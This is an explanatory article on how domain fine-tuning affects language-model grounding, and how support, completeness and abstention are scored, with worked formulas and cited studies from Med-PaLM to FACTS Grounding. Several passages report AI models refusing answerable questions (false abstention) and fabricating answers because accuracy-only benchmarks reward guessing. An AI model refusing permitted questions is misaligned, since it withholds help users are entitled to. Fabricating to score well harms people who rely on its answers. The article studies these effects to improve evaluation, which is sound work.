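# Grounding and answer quality when a language model is fine-tuned on a narrow domain

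## What fine-tuning, grounding and answer quality mean

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a large and varied body of writing, and they or their customers often train it further on examples from one field, such as medicine, law or finance, which is called domain fine-tuning. They usually want answers that use the field's vocabulary and make only claims its documents support. Counting unsupported claims is not enough to show whether answers have improved, because the count can fall when the model becomes more accurate, when it becomes vaguer, or when it declines questions it used to answer.

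### Training by imitation

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, appends it and repeats the process until it picks a token that marks the end of the answer. No step checks whether a statement is true. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that training optimizes for plausible continuations rather than true ones. When the model lacks the answer, the most likely continuation is therefore still fluent and confident.

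Supervised fine-tuning keeps this machinery and changes the examples. Each example pairs a prompt *x* with a demonstrated answer, a sequence of tokens *y*₁ to *y*_T. Training adjusts the model's weights, θ, to lower this loss, averaged over the examples:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here π is the probability that the model gives to the next token of the demonstrated answer, given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. A probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, and a probability of 0.05 adds about 3. Developers commonly compute the loss only on the answer's tokens. *TUDUM* (2026), which describes a Turkish-language reasoning model, does this by multiplying the loss on each answer token by one and the loss on each prompt token by zero.

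*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) points out that the supervised fine-tuning loss treats the demonstrated token as the only right one. Let *p* be the probability the model currently gives a token, and *Q* the target, which is 1 for the demonstrated token and 0 for all others. The gradient of the loss with respect to that token's raw score is *p* − *Q*. Each training step therefore raises the demonstrated token's score and lowers the scores of all other tokens, including any that would have begun an equally good or better answer.

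Every token in the demonstration is therefore a target, including the end marker, so short demonstrations teach short answers. The model learns hedges and tone in the same way. If the expert declines to answer in some demonstrations, training raises the probability of declining on similar prompts, but the loss contains no record of why the expert declined. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), imitation teaches a model the format and phrasing of good answers, but not what to do when a situation matches none of the examples.

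Length is the easiest of these effects to measure, but even changes in length are hard to trace to a cause. In *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* (2026), Mayo Clinic researchers tuned Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 450 questions and answers about recovery from surgery. The average answer shrank from 561 words to 105. But the untuned model averaged only 113 words when given retrieved documents. The prompt may account for much of the drop, because both the tuned model and the one with retrieval had prompt instructions that the 561-word baseline lacked.

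### LoRA

Updating every weight of a large model is expensive. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method from 2021, freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns, it learns a matrix *B* of size *d* × *r* and a matrix *A* of size *r* × *k*, and the model then computes with

$$W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where the rank *r* is a small number and α a fixed scale. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries; at rank 16 the two thin matrices have 131,072 between them, less than 1% as many. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Teaching Nemotron Greek*, used rank 16 on a model with about 30 billion weights and trained 439 million, or 1.37% of the total.

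Because LoRA trains so few weights, it may change a model's manner but not its knowledge. In *Beyond QA Pairs*, Ratnakar, Talasila and colleagues (2025) propose that this is because LoRA mostly alters the attention layers, which carry information between positions in the text, whereas researchers think that facts sit mainly in the feed-forward layers. They tuned one copy of Llama-2 7B, now an old model, on conceptual questions about data centres and another on factual ones. Three model judges (language models that grade answers) all scored the conceptual copy higher; GPT-3.5 Turbo, for instance, gave it 4.02 and the factual copy 3.62. But each copy was tested on its own kind of question, so the gap could mean that the factual questions were harder.

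The mechanism also depends on where the engineer attaches the correction. Kirouane and Petrocheilos attached theirs to both the attention and feed-forward layers, and report that adapting attention alone left their model worse than no tuning at all. In *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) compared medical models with the general models they were built from and found the weights and internal activity largely unchanged. Yet when they removed what tuning had added, one medical model's average score on medical tests fell from 72.4% to 25.3%, and another's from 80.2% to 74.4%. A small change to the weights can evidently make a large difference to the answers, and not only to their style.

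### Closed-book answers and retrieved passages

In closed-book answering, a model can use only the information stored in its weights. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) also gives it relevant passages from a document collection. The system splits the documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. For each question, it finds the nearest passages and adds them to the prompt. The Mayo Clinic researchers split about 360 pages of patient-education material into overlapping chunks, scored them on both meaning and keywords shared with the question, and supplied the best 20 for each question.

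Retrieval can substantially change how the same model answers. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about the video game Minecraft. With five retrieved passages, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on answerable questions rose from 26.5% to 68.1%. One unanswerable question concerned copper horse armor, which entered the game's wiki after the document collection's cut-off date. Without passages, Llama answered that it gives eight armor points, when the true figure is four. With passages that covered only older kinds of armor, Llama declined to answer. For 9% of the answerable questions, retrieval missed the passage that held the answer.

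When a model answers closed-book, domain fine-tuning has to put the field's facts into the weights, which works unevenly. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026), tuned models reached up to 80% accuracy on questions similar to the training data and 0% on newly introduced entities with uncommon names. When the model uses retrieval, the facts can stay in the documents, and tuning can focus on how the model reads and uses them.

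### Support, correctness and completeness

Grounding, or support, is how well a given source backs an answer's claims; some papers call it faithfulness. Correctness is whether the answer matches the facts or an expert's reference answer. Completeness is the share of the necessary content that the answer includes.

An invented example, with figures that are not medical guidance, shows how the three can differ. A patient asks when a surgical drain will come out. The hospital's current leaflet says it is removed after two consecutive days with output below 30 ml. An old edition, still in the document collection, says one day below 50 ml.

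| Answer | Does the supplied passage support it? | Is it correct? | Is it complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "After two consecutive days below 30 ml." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "When output is low." | Yes | Too vague to mark | No |
| "After two consecutive days below 30 ml, usually by day five." | Not the last phrase | The rule is; "day five" is invented | Yes |
| "I can't answer that. Please ask your surgeon." | Makes no claim about the drain | Withheld | No |
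| "After one day below 50 ml." (The system retrieved the old edition.) | Yes | No | No |

A check for unsupported claims catches only the answer with "day five" in it. The vague answer and the refusal both pass, although the patient learns almost nothing from either. The answer from the old leaflet passes too, and it could lead someone to remove the drain too early.

Such errors occur in practice. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes an audit of 606 instances that an automatic checker had flagged in answers about heart disease. Experts confirmed 284 as fabrications and attributed 37 to mismatched versions of the guidelines. Numeric thresholds, like the one in the drain rule, were the most common type of confirmed fabrication.

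An answer can also be correct without being supported by the supplied passages. Kirouane and Petrocheilos built on a Greek document reader that, before any tuning, gave correct answers 29.4% of the time but answers faithful to the passages only 25.2% of the time. They attribute the gap to facts that the model already had in its weights and did not take from the passages.

Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) scored these qualities separately in *LaMDA*, a paper on Google's dialogue model of the same name. They defined groundedness as the share of responses supported by authoritative sources, counting only responses that make claims about the external world. "Informativeness" is the number of those supported responses divided by the number of all responses. If a chatbot made factual claims in 20 of 100 replies and 18 of those had support, it would score 90% on groundedness and 18% on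 informativeness. They also scored conversational quality separately, and split it into parts because a trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" had scored 70% for making sense.

### Where the fabrications go

Each answer falls into one of four classes: correct, wrong, partial or ambiguous, and withheld. As shares of all the questions, they sum to one:

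$$C + W + P + A = 1$$

where *A* stands for abstention, the usual term for declining to answer. In this accounting an answer with a fabricated claim counts as wrong even if the rest of it is right, so the "day five" answer is wrong. So is the answer from the old leaflet, though nobody could call it fabricated. A grader who looked only for the drain rule would have marked "day five" correct, which is why evaluators need to settle the rule before they compare two models.

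Existing evaluations use schemes similar to this one. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, grades responses as correct, partially correct, incorrect or abstentions. *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (2026), a study of models that extract data from patient records, uses exact matches, partial matches, mismatches and declinations. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on an open family of models, grades answers to short factual questions as correct, hallucinated or refused. It has no class for partial answers, so a vague reply has to go into one of these three.

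Because the shares sum to one, a fall in one class means an equal rise elsewhere. Suppose that a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 correct and 30 wrong, with 5 partial and 5 withheld. Fine-tuning then cuts the wrong answers to 10. If the other 20 became correct, the model now gets 80 right. If they became vague, it still gets 60 right and has 25 partial answers. If it now declines those questions, it gets 60 right and withholds 25. A report that gave only the fall in wrong answers would be identical in all three cases. (A fabrication can also give way to some other error, and then the wrong share does not move at all.)

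Thakur and colleagues' results include a real case, though the difference came from a setting rather than fine-tuning. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without "thinking", a stretch of written reasoning before the answer. Without thinking, the model responded that it had no answer to 87.7% of unanswerable questions, compared with 73.7% with thinking. It also attempted fewer of the answerable questions, 78.7% compared with 96.0%. Accuracy on the answerable questions it attempted was nearly the same, 72.2% without thinking and 72.6% with it. Accuracy over all answerable questions was 56.8% without thinking and 69.7% with it, nearly all because the model withheld more answers without thinking.

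Totals can still hide changes that cancel out. If ten wrong answers become correct and ten correct ones become refusals, the share of correct answers stays the same. Comparing the answers to each question before and after fine-tuning reveals these changes. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) splits the test questions by whether the original model answered them correctly. The tuned model should still answer the first group correctly and learn to decline the rest. A refusal on a question that the model could have answered, from its source or its own knowledge, is a false abstention.

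### The trade-off as a hypothesis

The hypothesis is that domain fine-tuning reduces the number of fabricated claims but increases the number of partial or withheld answers. A fair test must use the same questions, prompts and passages before and after tuning, and count all four classes. The published evidence shows three patterns, only one of which is a trade-off.

Fine-tuning can make a model's answers both more correct and better supported by the passages it is given. After tuning, 66.9% of the answers the Greek reader attempted were correct and 84.5% were faithful to its passages. It became only slightly more cautious, with false abstentions rising from 0.4% to 3.4% of answerable questions.

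A model can also have a low hallucination rate but refuse many answerable questions. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) cites a result from HalluLens, a benchmark for fabricated answers. On one factual task, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct had the lowest hallucination rate among the answers it attempted, but it refused 56.77% of the questions that had answers. Because this is a general-purpose model, the result shows that the trade-off exists but leaves open whether domain fine-tuning produces it.

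In the remaining pattern, fine-tuning increases fabrication, which contradicts the hypothesis. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 1,000 examples of financial writing and had it summarise company reports. Invented sums of money appeared in 5.4% of the original model's summaries and 82.5% of the tuned model's. With 3,500 examples the rate fell to 64.6%, which Li and Liu attribute to repetition rather than better grounding. On some inputs the model repeated a single sentence until it reached the length limit, leaving less opportunity to invent a figure.

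## How support, correctness and caution are scored

To tell which pattern a tuned model follows, an evaluator has to measure how well its claims are supported, how much of the necessary content they include, and how often it answers at all. Researchers combine these measurements in different ways, and the method they choose can determine which of two models scores higher.

### Claims and required facts

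The standard way to measure support is to take each answer apart. A person or a program splits it into claims, discards sentences that assert nothing checkable, and compares every remaining claim with the source. Support precision, *S*, is the share of claims that pass:

$$S = \frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims in the answer}}$$

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied this method to 14 models answering 222 synthetic clinical questions from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. They told each model to follow every claim with a word-for-word quotation from the guidelines. Their software removed the quotations and split the remaining prose into sentences. A model judge then picked out the sentences that made a clinical claim and decided whether the attached quotation supported the claim fully, partly or not at all.

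A model's support rate depends heavily on how the evaluator treats partial support. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 645 claims. The judge found 244 of them fully supported and 399 partly supported, so the support rate is 38% if only full support counts and nearly 100% if partial support also counts. One of the partly supported claims recommended low-dose aspirin in pregnancy from the twelfth week, but the quotation gave only the dose and the purpose. The guideline sections that the model had read usually contained the missing detail, and searching them raised the share of all the model's claims with full support from 37.1% to 85.1%. The low strict score is therefore due far more to quotations that were too short than to invented facts. Google Cloud's commercial checker, which scores support from 0 to 1, treats a partly supported claim as ungrounded, according to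 its documentation, *Check grounding with RAG*.

Support precision does not measure what an answer leaves out, but experts readily notice omissions. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to assess answers about their own papers. One scientist described an answer about the testing of a microphone array as "accurate but incomplete" because it omitted the main test, from which the team had learned most of its lessons.

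To score omissions, the evaluator lists the facts that a good answer must contain and measures recall, *R*:

$$R = \frac{\text{required facts that the answer includes}}{\text{all required facts}}$$

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark for long reports on computer science. Software compiles a list of required points for each question, and a model judge scores each answer by the fraction of those points it covers.

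The harmonic mean of the two measures, known as F1, is high only when both are high:

$$F_1 = \frac{2SR}{S+R}$$

Suppose a leaflet on surgical drains contains five facts a patient needs. One answer makes eight claims, of which the leaflet supports six, and includes four of the five facts. Its precision is 0.75, its recall 0.80 and its F1 0.77. Another answer states one of the five facts and nothing else. Its precision is 1, its recall 0.20 and its F1 0.33. An evaluator who looked only at precision would choose the second answer.

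Short answers gain even more when the evaluator passes or fails whole answers. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of being unsupported, an answer with two claims has about a 90% chance of having none unsupported, and an answer with ten has about a 60% chance. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2024), a Stanford test of AI tools for legal research, reports signs of this effect. Westlaw's tool gave false or falsely cited answers more often than its two commercial rivals and also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219 and 175. Magesh and colleagues note that a longer answer contains more statements that could be wrong.

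The names of these measures can mislead. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, use "citation recall" for the share of an answer's statements that its citations fully support, which is support precision under another name. Their "citation precision" is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany:

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{T_{\text{full}} + T_{\text{part}}}{N}$$

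Here *N* is the number of citations, and *T*_full is the number that fully support their statement on their own. *T*_part is the number that support part of their statement, in cases where no single citation supports all of it but the statement's citations together do. Neither measure checks whether an answer includes the required facts, so an answer can score perfectly on both and still omit most of what the reader asked for.

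Liu and colleagues' results are now of historical interest, but they were an early sign that answers can seem useful without being well supported. In February and March 2023, the team put 1,450 queries to each of four search engines that wrote answers with citations. Annotators found that the citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and rated how helpful and informative each answer seemed. Bing Chat had the highest citation precision, 89.5%, and the lowest rating, 4.34 out of 5. YouChat had the lowest precision, 63.6%, and the highest rating, 4.62. Across the four engines, the correlation between precision and rating was −0.96.

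The proposed explanation is that the products copied text from web pages, which support the copied text whether or not it answers the question. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat reproduced passages about biological evolution. This explanation is plausible, but a correlation across four products is weak evidence, and the ratings differed by less than 0.3 of a point. The annotators were also judging how helpful an answer seemed, so a confident but made-up answer could have been rated highly.

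### Coverage, selective risk and false abstention

Claim-level scores cover only the answers that a model gives. To include the questions it declines, evaluators use measures built from the shares of correct (*C*), wrong (*W*), partial (*P*) and withheld (*A*) answers. Coverage is the share of questions that the model attempts, and selective risk is the error rate among them:

$$\text{coverage} = 1 - A \qquad\qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{W}{1-A}$$

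The false abstention rate is

$$\text{false abstention rate} = \frac{\text{answerable questions withheld}}{\text{all answerable questions}}$$

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, put 142 factual questions to five models, first in full and then with a key detail missing. A question about Geronimo's tribe, for example, asked only about "this chief". Coverage, the share of prompts the models tried to answer, fell from 98.3% to 66.3% because the models often asked what the user meant. Selective risk, the share of those attempts that were wrong, rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. The share of all prompts that received a wrong answer still fell, from 38.5% to 34.5%, because the models attempted fewer questions, so that measure alone would look like a small improvement.

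Graders can also undercount abstentions by misclassifying them. Sadi and colleagues' two raters agreed closely on correctness, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.853 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). But both had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, and because they made the same mistake, their agreement didn't reveal it. On review, the researchers relabelled 247 of the 1,420 factual replies as abstentions.

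Now take an invented comparison between a base model and a tuned one, on 100 questions that the supplied documents can answer:

| | Correct | Wrong | Partial | Withheld | Coverage | Selective risk | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 66 | 26 | 6 | 2 | 98% | 26.5% | 2% |
| Tuned model | 56 | 8 | 18 | 18 | 82% | 9.8% | 18% |

The tuned model's selective risk is little more than a third of the base model's, but the formula counts a vague answer as an attempt and not as an error. If vague answers count as errors, the improvement almost disappears, with a risk of 32.7% for the base model and 31.7% for the tuned one.

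The false abstention rates also depend on how false abstention is defined. Here every refusal counts as false because every question is answerable from the documents. An evaluator might prefer to count only refusals on questions that the base model got right. That count requires results for each question, since these totals are compatible with any number from 0 to 18.

### Penalising wrong answers

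Most tests report plain accuracy, which gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal. A model with a 5% chance of being right gains 0.05 points on average by guessing and nothing by refusing, so it should always guess.

A penalty for errors changes this. Let a correct answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*. If the model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

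$$p - (1-p)L$$

This exceeds zero, the score for abstaining, only when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

An evaluator who wants answers only above some level of confidence, *t*, sets the right-hand side equal to *t* and solves for the penalty:

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, 75% requires 3 points, and 90% requires 9. The evaluator can instead give *t* points for abstaining, where *t* is the threshold, and nothing for a wrong answer. This changes the scale but not the best strategy.

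Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026) that accuracy-only tests help to explain why models still fabricate. They begin with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern and may appear only once in the training data. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a model trained this way will get such facts wrong at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of them that appeared only once.

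Later training can reduce these errors, for instance by teaching the model to say it does not know. But developers choose their data, methods and models partly by benchmark scores, and a method that replaces guesses with refusals usually lowers accuracy. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular evaluations and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even there, "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer with factual errors. They conclude that adding more hallucination tests will do little while the main tests still reward guessing.

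They give a real case of a ranking that depends on the penalty. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, two OpenAI models produced these results:

| | Correct | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, though it was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. A penalty of 0.08 per wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of about 8%, is enough to put GPT-5-mini ahead. At a penalty of 1, both models score below zero, so a program that declined every question would beat them.

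When the prompt stated that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini declined to answer only 1.5% of questions. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instruction, and its error rate rose to 76.7%. If its original answers stayed the same, only about one in eleven of the additional answers was correct, so it had missed few correct answers by abstaining.

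Kalai and colleagues call this kind of prompt an "open rubric" and want existing benchmarks to adopt it. They tested the idea on four leading models with a safeguard in which the model answers twice and the system withholds the answer if the two disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard cut the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71% to 61%, so a developer judging by accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the rule and a penalty of 1, the safeguard raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55, and the other three models improved too. The safeguard also helped when the stated penalty was zero, but that result provides little evidence about abstention because the system chose the better of the two answers instead of withholding one.

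The proposal's proponents acknowledge that users rarely state how confident they want a model to be. They also acknowledge that some errors in a single test are more serious than others, since a wrong lift capacity is worse than a wrong expansion of an acronym. Sadi and colleagues tested a prediction they drew from the *Nature* paper, that a model missing a key detail will usually guess and that its wording will not reveal the guess. Their models answered about two-thirds of the incomplete questions. They hedged in 27.3% of their wrong answers to these questions and in 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that chance could explain. This behaviour fits the theory, but the experiment did not examine how the models had been trained, so it cannot show that benchmarks caused the behaviour.

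### What a vague answer is worth

Kalai and colleagues grade every answer as correct, wrong or withheld, and describe this as a deliberate simplification. Domain fine-tuning can also produce vague answers, and their value affects the result. In the invented comparison, with partial answers worth zero, the base model scores 66 − 26*L* and the tuned model 56 − 8*L*. The two are equal when

$$10 = 18L, \quad\text{so}\quad L = \frac{10}{18} \approx 0.56 \quad\text{and}\quad t = \frac{10}{28} \approx 0.36$$

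If the penalty for each error is below 5/9 of a point, the base model scores higher than the tuned model because its ten additional correct answers outweigh its eighteen additional errors. Above that penalty, the tuned model scores higher. At a penalty of 1, for example, it leads by 48 to 40.

Other values for a partial answer move the tie:

| A partial answer counts as | Base model's score | Tuned model's score | Penalty at the tie | Threshold *t* |
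|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 66 − 32*L* | 56 − 26*L* | 1.67 | 0.63 |
| Zero | 66 − 26*L* | 56 − 8*L* | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Half a correct answer | 69 − 26*L* | 65 − 8*L* | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| A correct answer | 72 − 26*L* | 74 − 8*L* | None; the tuned model always leads | None |

Which of these values is right depends on the use. A clinician who can look up the missing detail may find half credit fair. For a patient deciding whether to remove a drain, the answer "when output is low" may be worth nothing, and it does harm if the patient guesses what "low" means.

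Half credit also gives a model a reason to be vague. Suppose that it can always find a vague answer that earns *h* points without risk. It should then be specific only if its expected score for doing so is higher than *h*:

$$p - (1-p)L > h, \quad\text{so}\quad p > \frac{h+L}{1+L}$$

If a wrong answer loses one point, giving half credit for vague answers raises from 50% to 75% the confidence a model needs before a specific answer scores better on average. With no penalty, the threshold rises from zero to 50%. An evaluator who used such a score to choose among tuned models would tend to select the vaguer ones, and could then mistake their vagueness for an effect of fine-tuning itself.

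Some evaluators take the harmonic mean of accuracy and accuracy on attempted questions, which sets a penalty for errors implicitly, so they don't have to choose one. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of factuality tests from Google, reports this score for questions that models answer from memory. OpenAI's o3 had higher accuracy than GPT-5, 57.0% against 55.7%, but it declined only 1.9% of the questions, while GPT-5 declined 13.3%. GPT-5 was right on 64.3% of its attempts and o3 on 58.2%, which gave GPT-5 the higher harmonic mean, 59.7 against 57.6. For the invented models, the same formula gives 66.7 for the base model and 61.5 for the tuned one.

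### Scoring adequacy and support separately

A scheme with separate checks can avoid some of these problems. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced one in FACTS Grounding, a test in which models write long answers from a supplied document. The documents come from fields such as finance, medicine and law, and the longest are about 32,000 tokens. The first version used Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges. The current version, which Cheng and colleagues describe, keeps the same questions but uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, with a revised prompt.

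Each judge fails an answer that contains any claim the document does not support. The judges also decide whether the answer adequately addresses the request. If it does not, it is ineligible and counts as inaccurate, even if the document fully supports it. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell, and the reply is that the company "faced challenges". The financial report supports this, but the reply is ineligible because it gives no reasons.

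The adequacy check blocks the easiest way of gaming a support score. But it is a yes-or-no decision, so it does not measure how many required facts an adequate answer includes. The final score also combines the two checks, so a reader who sees only that score cannot tell vague answers from fabricated ones. Trust-Score, a measure for models that cite sources or refuse to answer, has a similar problem because it averages refusal, correctness and citation quality.

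Cheng and colleagues' results on questions about images are more informative because they include both parts of the score. Gemini 2.5 Pro included the essential facts in 67.7% of its answers and avoided contradictions in 58.8%. For GPT-5, the figures were 59.9% and 64.7%. The combined scores were close, at 46.9% for Gemini and 44.1% for GPT-5, and don't show that Gemini tended to include more of the essential facts while GPT-5 tended to make fewer errors.

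Magesh and colleagues divide answers differently. They first ask whether an answer is correct, incorrect or a refusal. If it is correct, they check its citations, which may support the key statements, fail to support them or be missing. These judgments give three final classes:

- An accurate answer is correct and has valid citations.
- An incomplete answer is a refusal, or a correct answer without citations for its key statements.
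- A hallucinated answer is incorrect, or cites a source that does not support it.

Their standard for support is stricter in one respect than FACTS Grounding's. A citation must point to law that applies, so an answer that faithfully repeats an overruled case counts as hallucinated. A FACTS judge would pass that answer because it compares answers only with the supplied document. The answer drawn from the outdated drain leaflet would also be a hallucination under the legal standard.

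The researchers asked three commercial tools 202 questions in spring 2024 and graded the answers by hand. A fourth person independently graded 48 of the answers and chose the original classification 85.4% of the time.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | About 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | About 34% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | Over 17% |

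Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI and about half as often as Westlaw, but its advantage over Westlaw came mostly from giving incomplete answers. Excluding incomplete answers, close to half of Practical Law AI's answers were hallucinated, similar to Westlaw's 45%, compared with about 21% for Lexis+ AI. Magesh and colleagues attribute Practical Law AI's many incomplete answers to its smaller library, which holds articles by its own lawyers and no general case law. Where the library lacked the answer, declining was the right response, not a false abstention.

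Magesh and colleagues count an answer as correct if what it states is true and relevant, even when it does not fully address the question. They therefore score a true but partial answer with a valid citation as accurate, and use "incomplete" mostly for refusals and answers that lack citations.

If every correct or vague answer in the invented comparison is true and has a valid citation, and every wrong answer lacks support, the legal classes make the tuned model slightly more accurate, with 74 accurate answers against the base model's 72. FACTS Grounding would give the base model 66 and the tuned model 56 if it found all the vague answers inadequate. The two schemes would then rank the models in opposite order on the same 200 answers, without either making an error.

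### How far to trust a model judge

Most of these schemes rely on model judges, because experts are slow and expensive. The judges make mistakes, and many are lenient. Cheng and colleagues compared judges with human ratings on 320 answers, of which people had found 252 grounded and 68 ungrounded. Their published precision and recall figures yield these counts for the judges that the two versions of FACTS Grounding use:

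| Judge | Version of the test | Ungrounded answers caught, of 68 | Grounded answers wrongly failed, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | First | 10 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | First | 19 | 54 |
| GPT-4o | First | 20 | 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Current | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | Current | 46 | 69 |

The first version's judges passed at least 48 of the 68 ungrounded answers. The current judges catch more, but GPT-5 also fails over a quarter of the grounded answers. Overall agreement with human ratings is a poor measure of these differences. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest agreement of the judges Cheng and colleagues tested, at 80.9%, but it passed 58 of the 68 ungrounded answers. Passing every answer would have given 78.8% agreement.

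Such errors shrink the measured effect of fine-tuning. Suppose that tuning cut the true share of ungrounded answers from 26% to 8%. With the error rates in the table, the measured share would fall from about 5% to 2% with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, and from about 38% to 31% with GPT-5. The real drop of 18 points would appear as a drop of 2 or 7 points. This assumes that each judge makes errors at the same rate on both models' answers. If tuning changes the style of the answers so that unsupported claims are harder to detect, the scores could even show an improvement where there was none.

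Judges do better on narrower tasks. Zhang and colleagues gave their judge one claim at a time with its quotation, and compared its verdicts with those of two people on 70 cases. The judge agreed with each person (kappa 0.858 and 0.810) about as well as the two people agreed with each other (0.853). This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the sample was small and both people were co-authors of the paper. When Grok 4.3 was used as the judge instead, its kappa with the original judge was 0.647, so the choice of judge still made some difference.

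A model judge's scores are more reliable when averaged over many answers than when used for single answers. Hwang and colleagues asked experts to rank reports from different research systems and compared the rankings with a model judge's scores using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was only 0.25 for individual reports, but between 0.40 and 0.70 for whole systems. The match was limited partly because the experts agreed with one another on just 55% of the comparisons. A model judge may therefore show which of two systems is better overall but still be a poor guide to which answers changed after tuning.

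Human experts also miss some errors. The scientists in Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study readily noticed incorrect and incomplete answers but tended to overlook subtle fabrications and citation errors. They found more of these after the researchers gave them a checklist of 20 kinds of error.

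## Clinical advice: two fine-tuned models rated by clinicians

Clinicians can judge both what an answer gets wrong and what it leaves out, so they are well placed to test the trade-off. Two research teams had clinicians rate a medical model's answers with and without fine-tuning, and both found the tuned answers more complete. Tuning may have added a few errors in the earlier study and appeared to remove many in the later one, but the later team also changed the prompt.

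### Med-PaLM

Google's Med-PaLM dates from 2022, and newer models have long since overtaken it. It was built from Flan-PaLM, a general-purpose model with 540 billion parameters. In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023) found that Flan-PaLM did well on multiple-choice medical exams but often gave poor answers to the questions patients ask. Retraining the whole model would have taken a lot of computing power, and good examples were scarce, so they used a less compute-intensive method they call instruction prompt tuning.

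This method leaves all the model's weights unchanged. A language model first converts each token of its prompt into a list of numbers, and in Flan-PaLM each list has 18,432 entries. The researchers placed 100 extra lists in front of the prompt, filled them with random values, and adjusted only those values to lower the usual training loss. After these lists came an ordinary written prompt with instructions and worked examples, and then the question. The extra lists contain about 1.84 million numbers, which is 0.0003% of the number of weights in the model.

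Five clinicians wrote the training answers and discarded any question for which they could not give an ideal answer, which left 65 examples. According to the preprint *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022), training ran for 200 steps of 32 examples each, so the model processed each example about a hundred times. Sixty-five answers cannot contain the medical knowledge needed for a different set of questions, so almost everything Med-PaLM added to its answers must have come from knowledge that Flan-PaLM already had.

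The test used 140 consumer questions that were not in the training set. Flan-PaLM, Med-PaLM and a group of clinicians each answered all 140. A separate panel of nine clinicians rated the answers without knowing their source, and each answer had one rater.

| Share of answers that | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted important information | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| Contained inappropriate or incorrect content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |
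| Agreed with the scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| Could have led to harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |

In the first two rows, the answers became much more complete and, if anything, slightly less accurate, which is the reverse of the hypothesised trade-off. Singhal and colleagues suggest that tuning taught the model to write more detailed answers, which leave out less but have more room for mistakes.

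The rise in incorrect content is too small to be sure of, however. If the two sets of ratings are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.161 \times 0.839}{140} + \frac{0.187 \times 0.813}{140}} \approx 0.045$$

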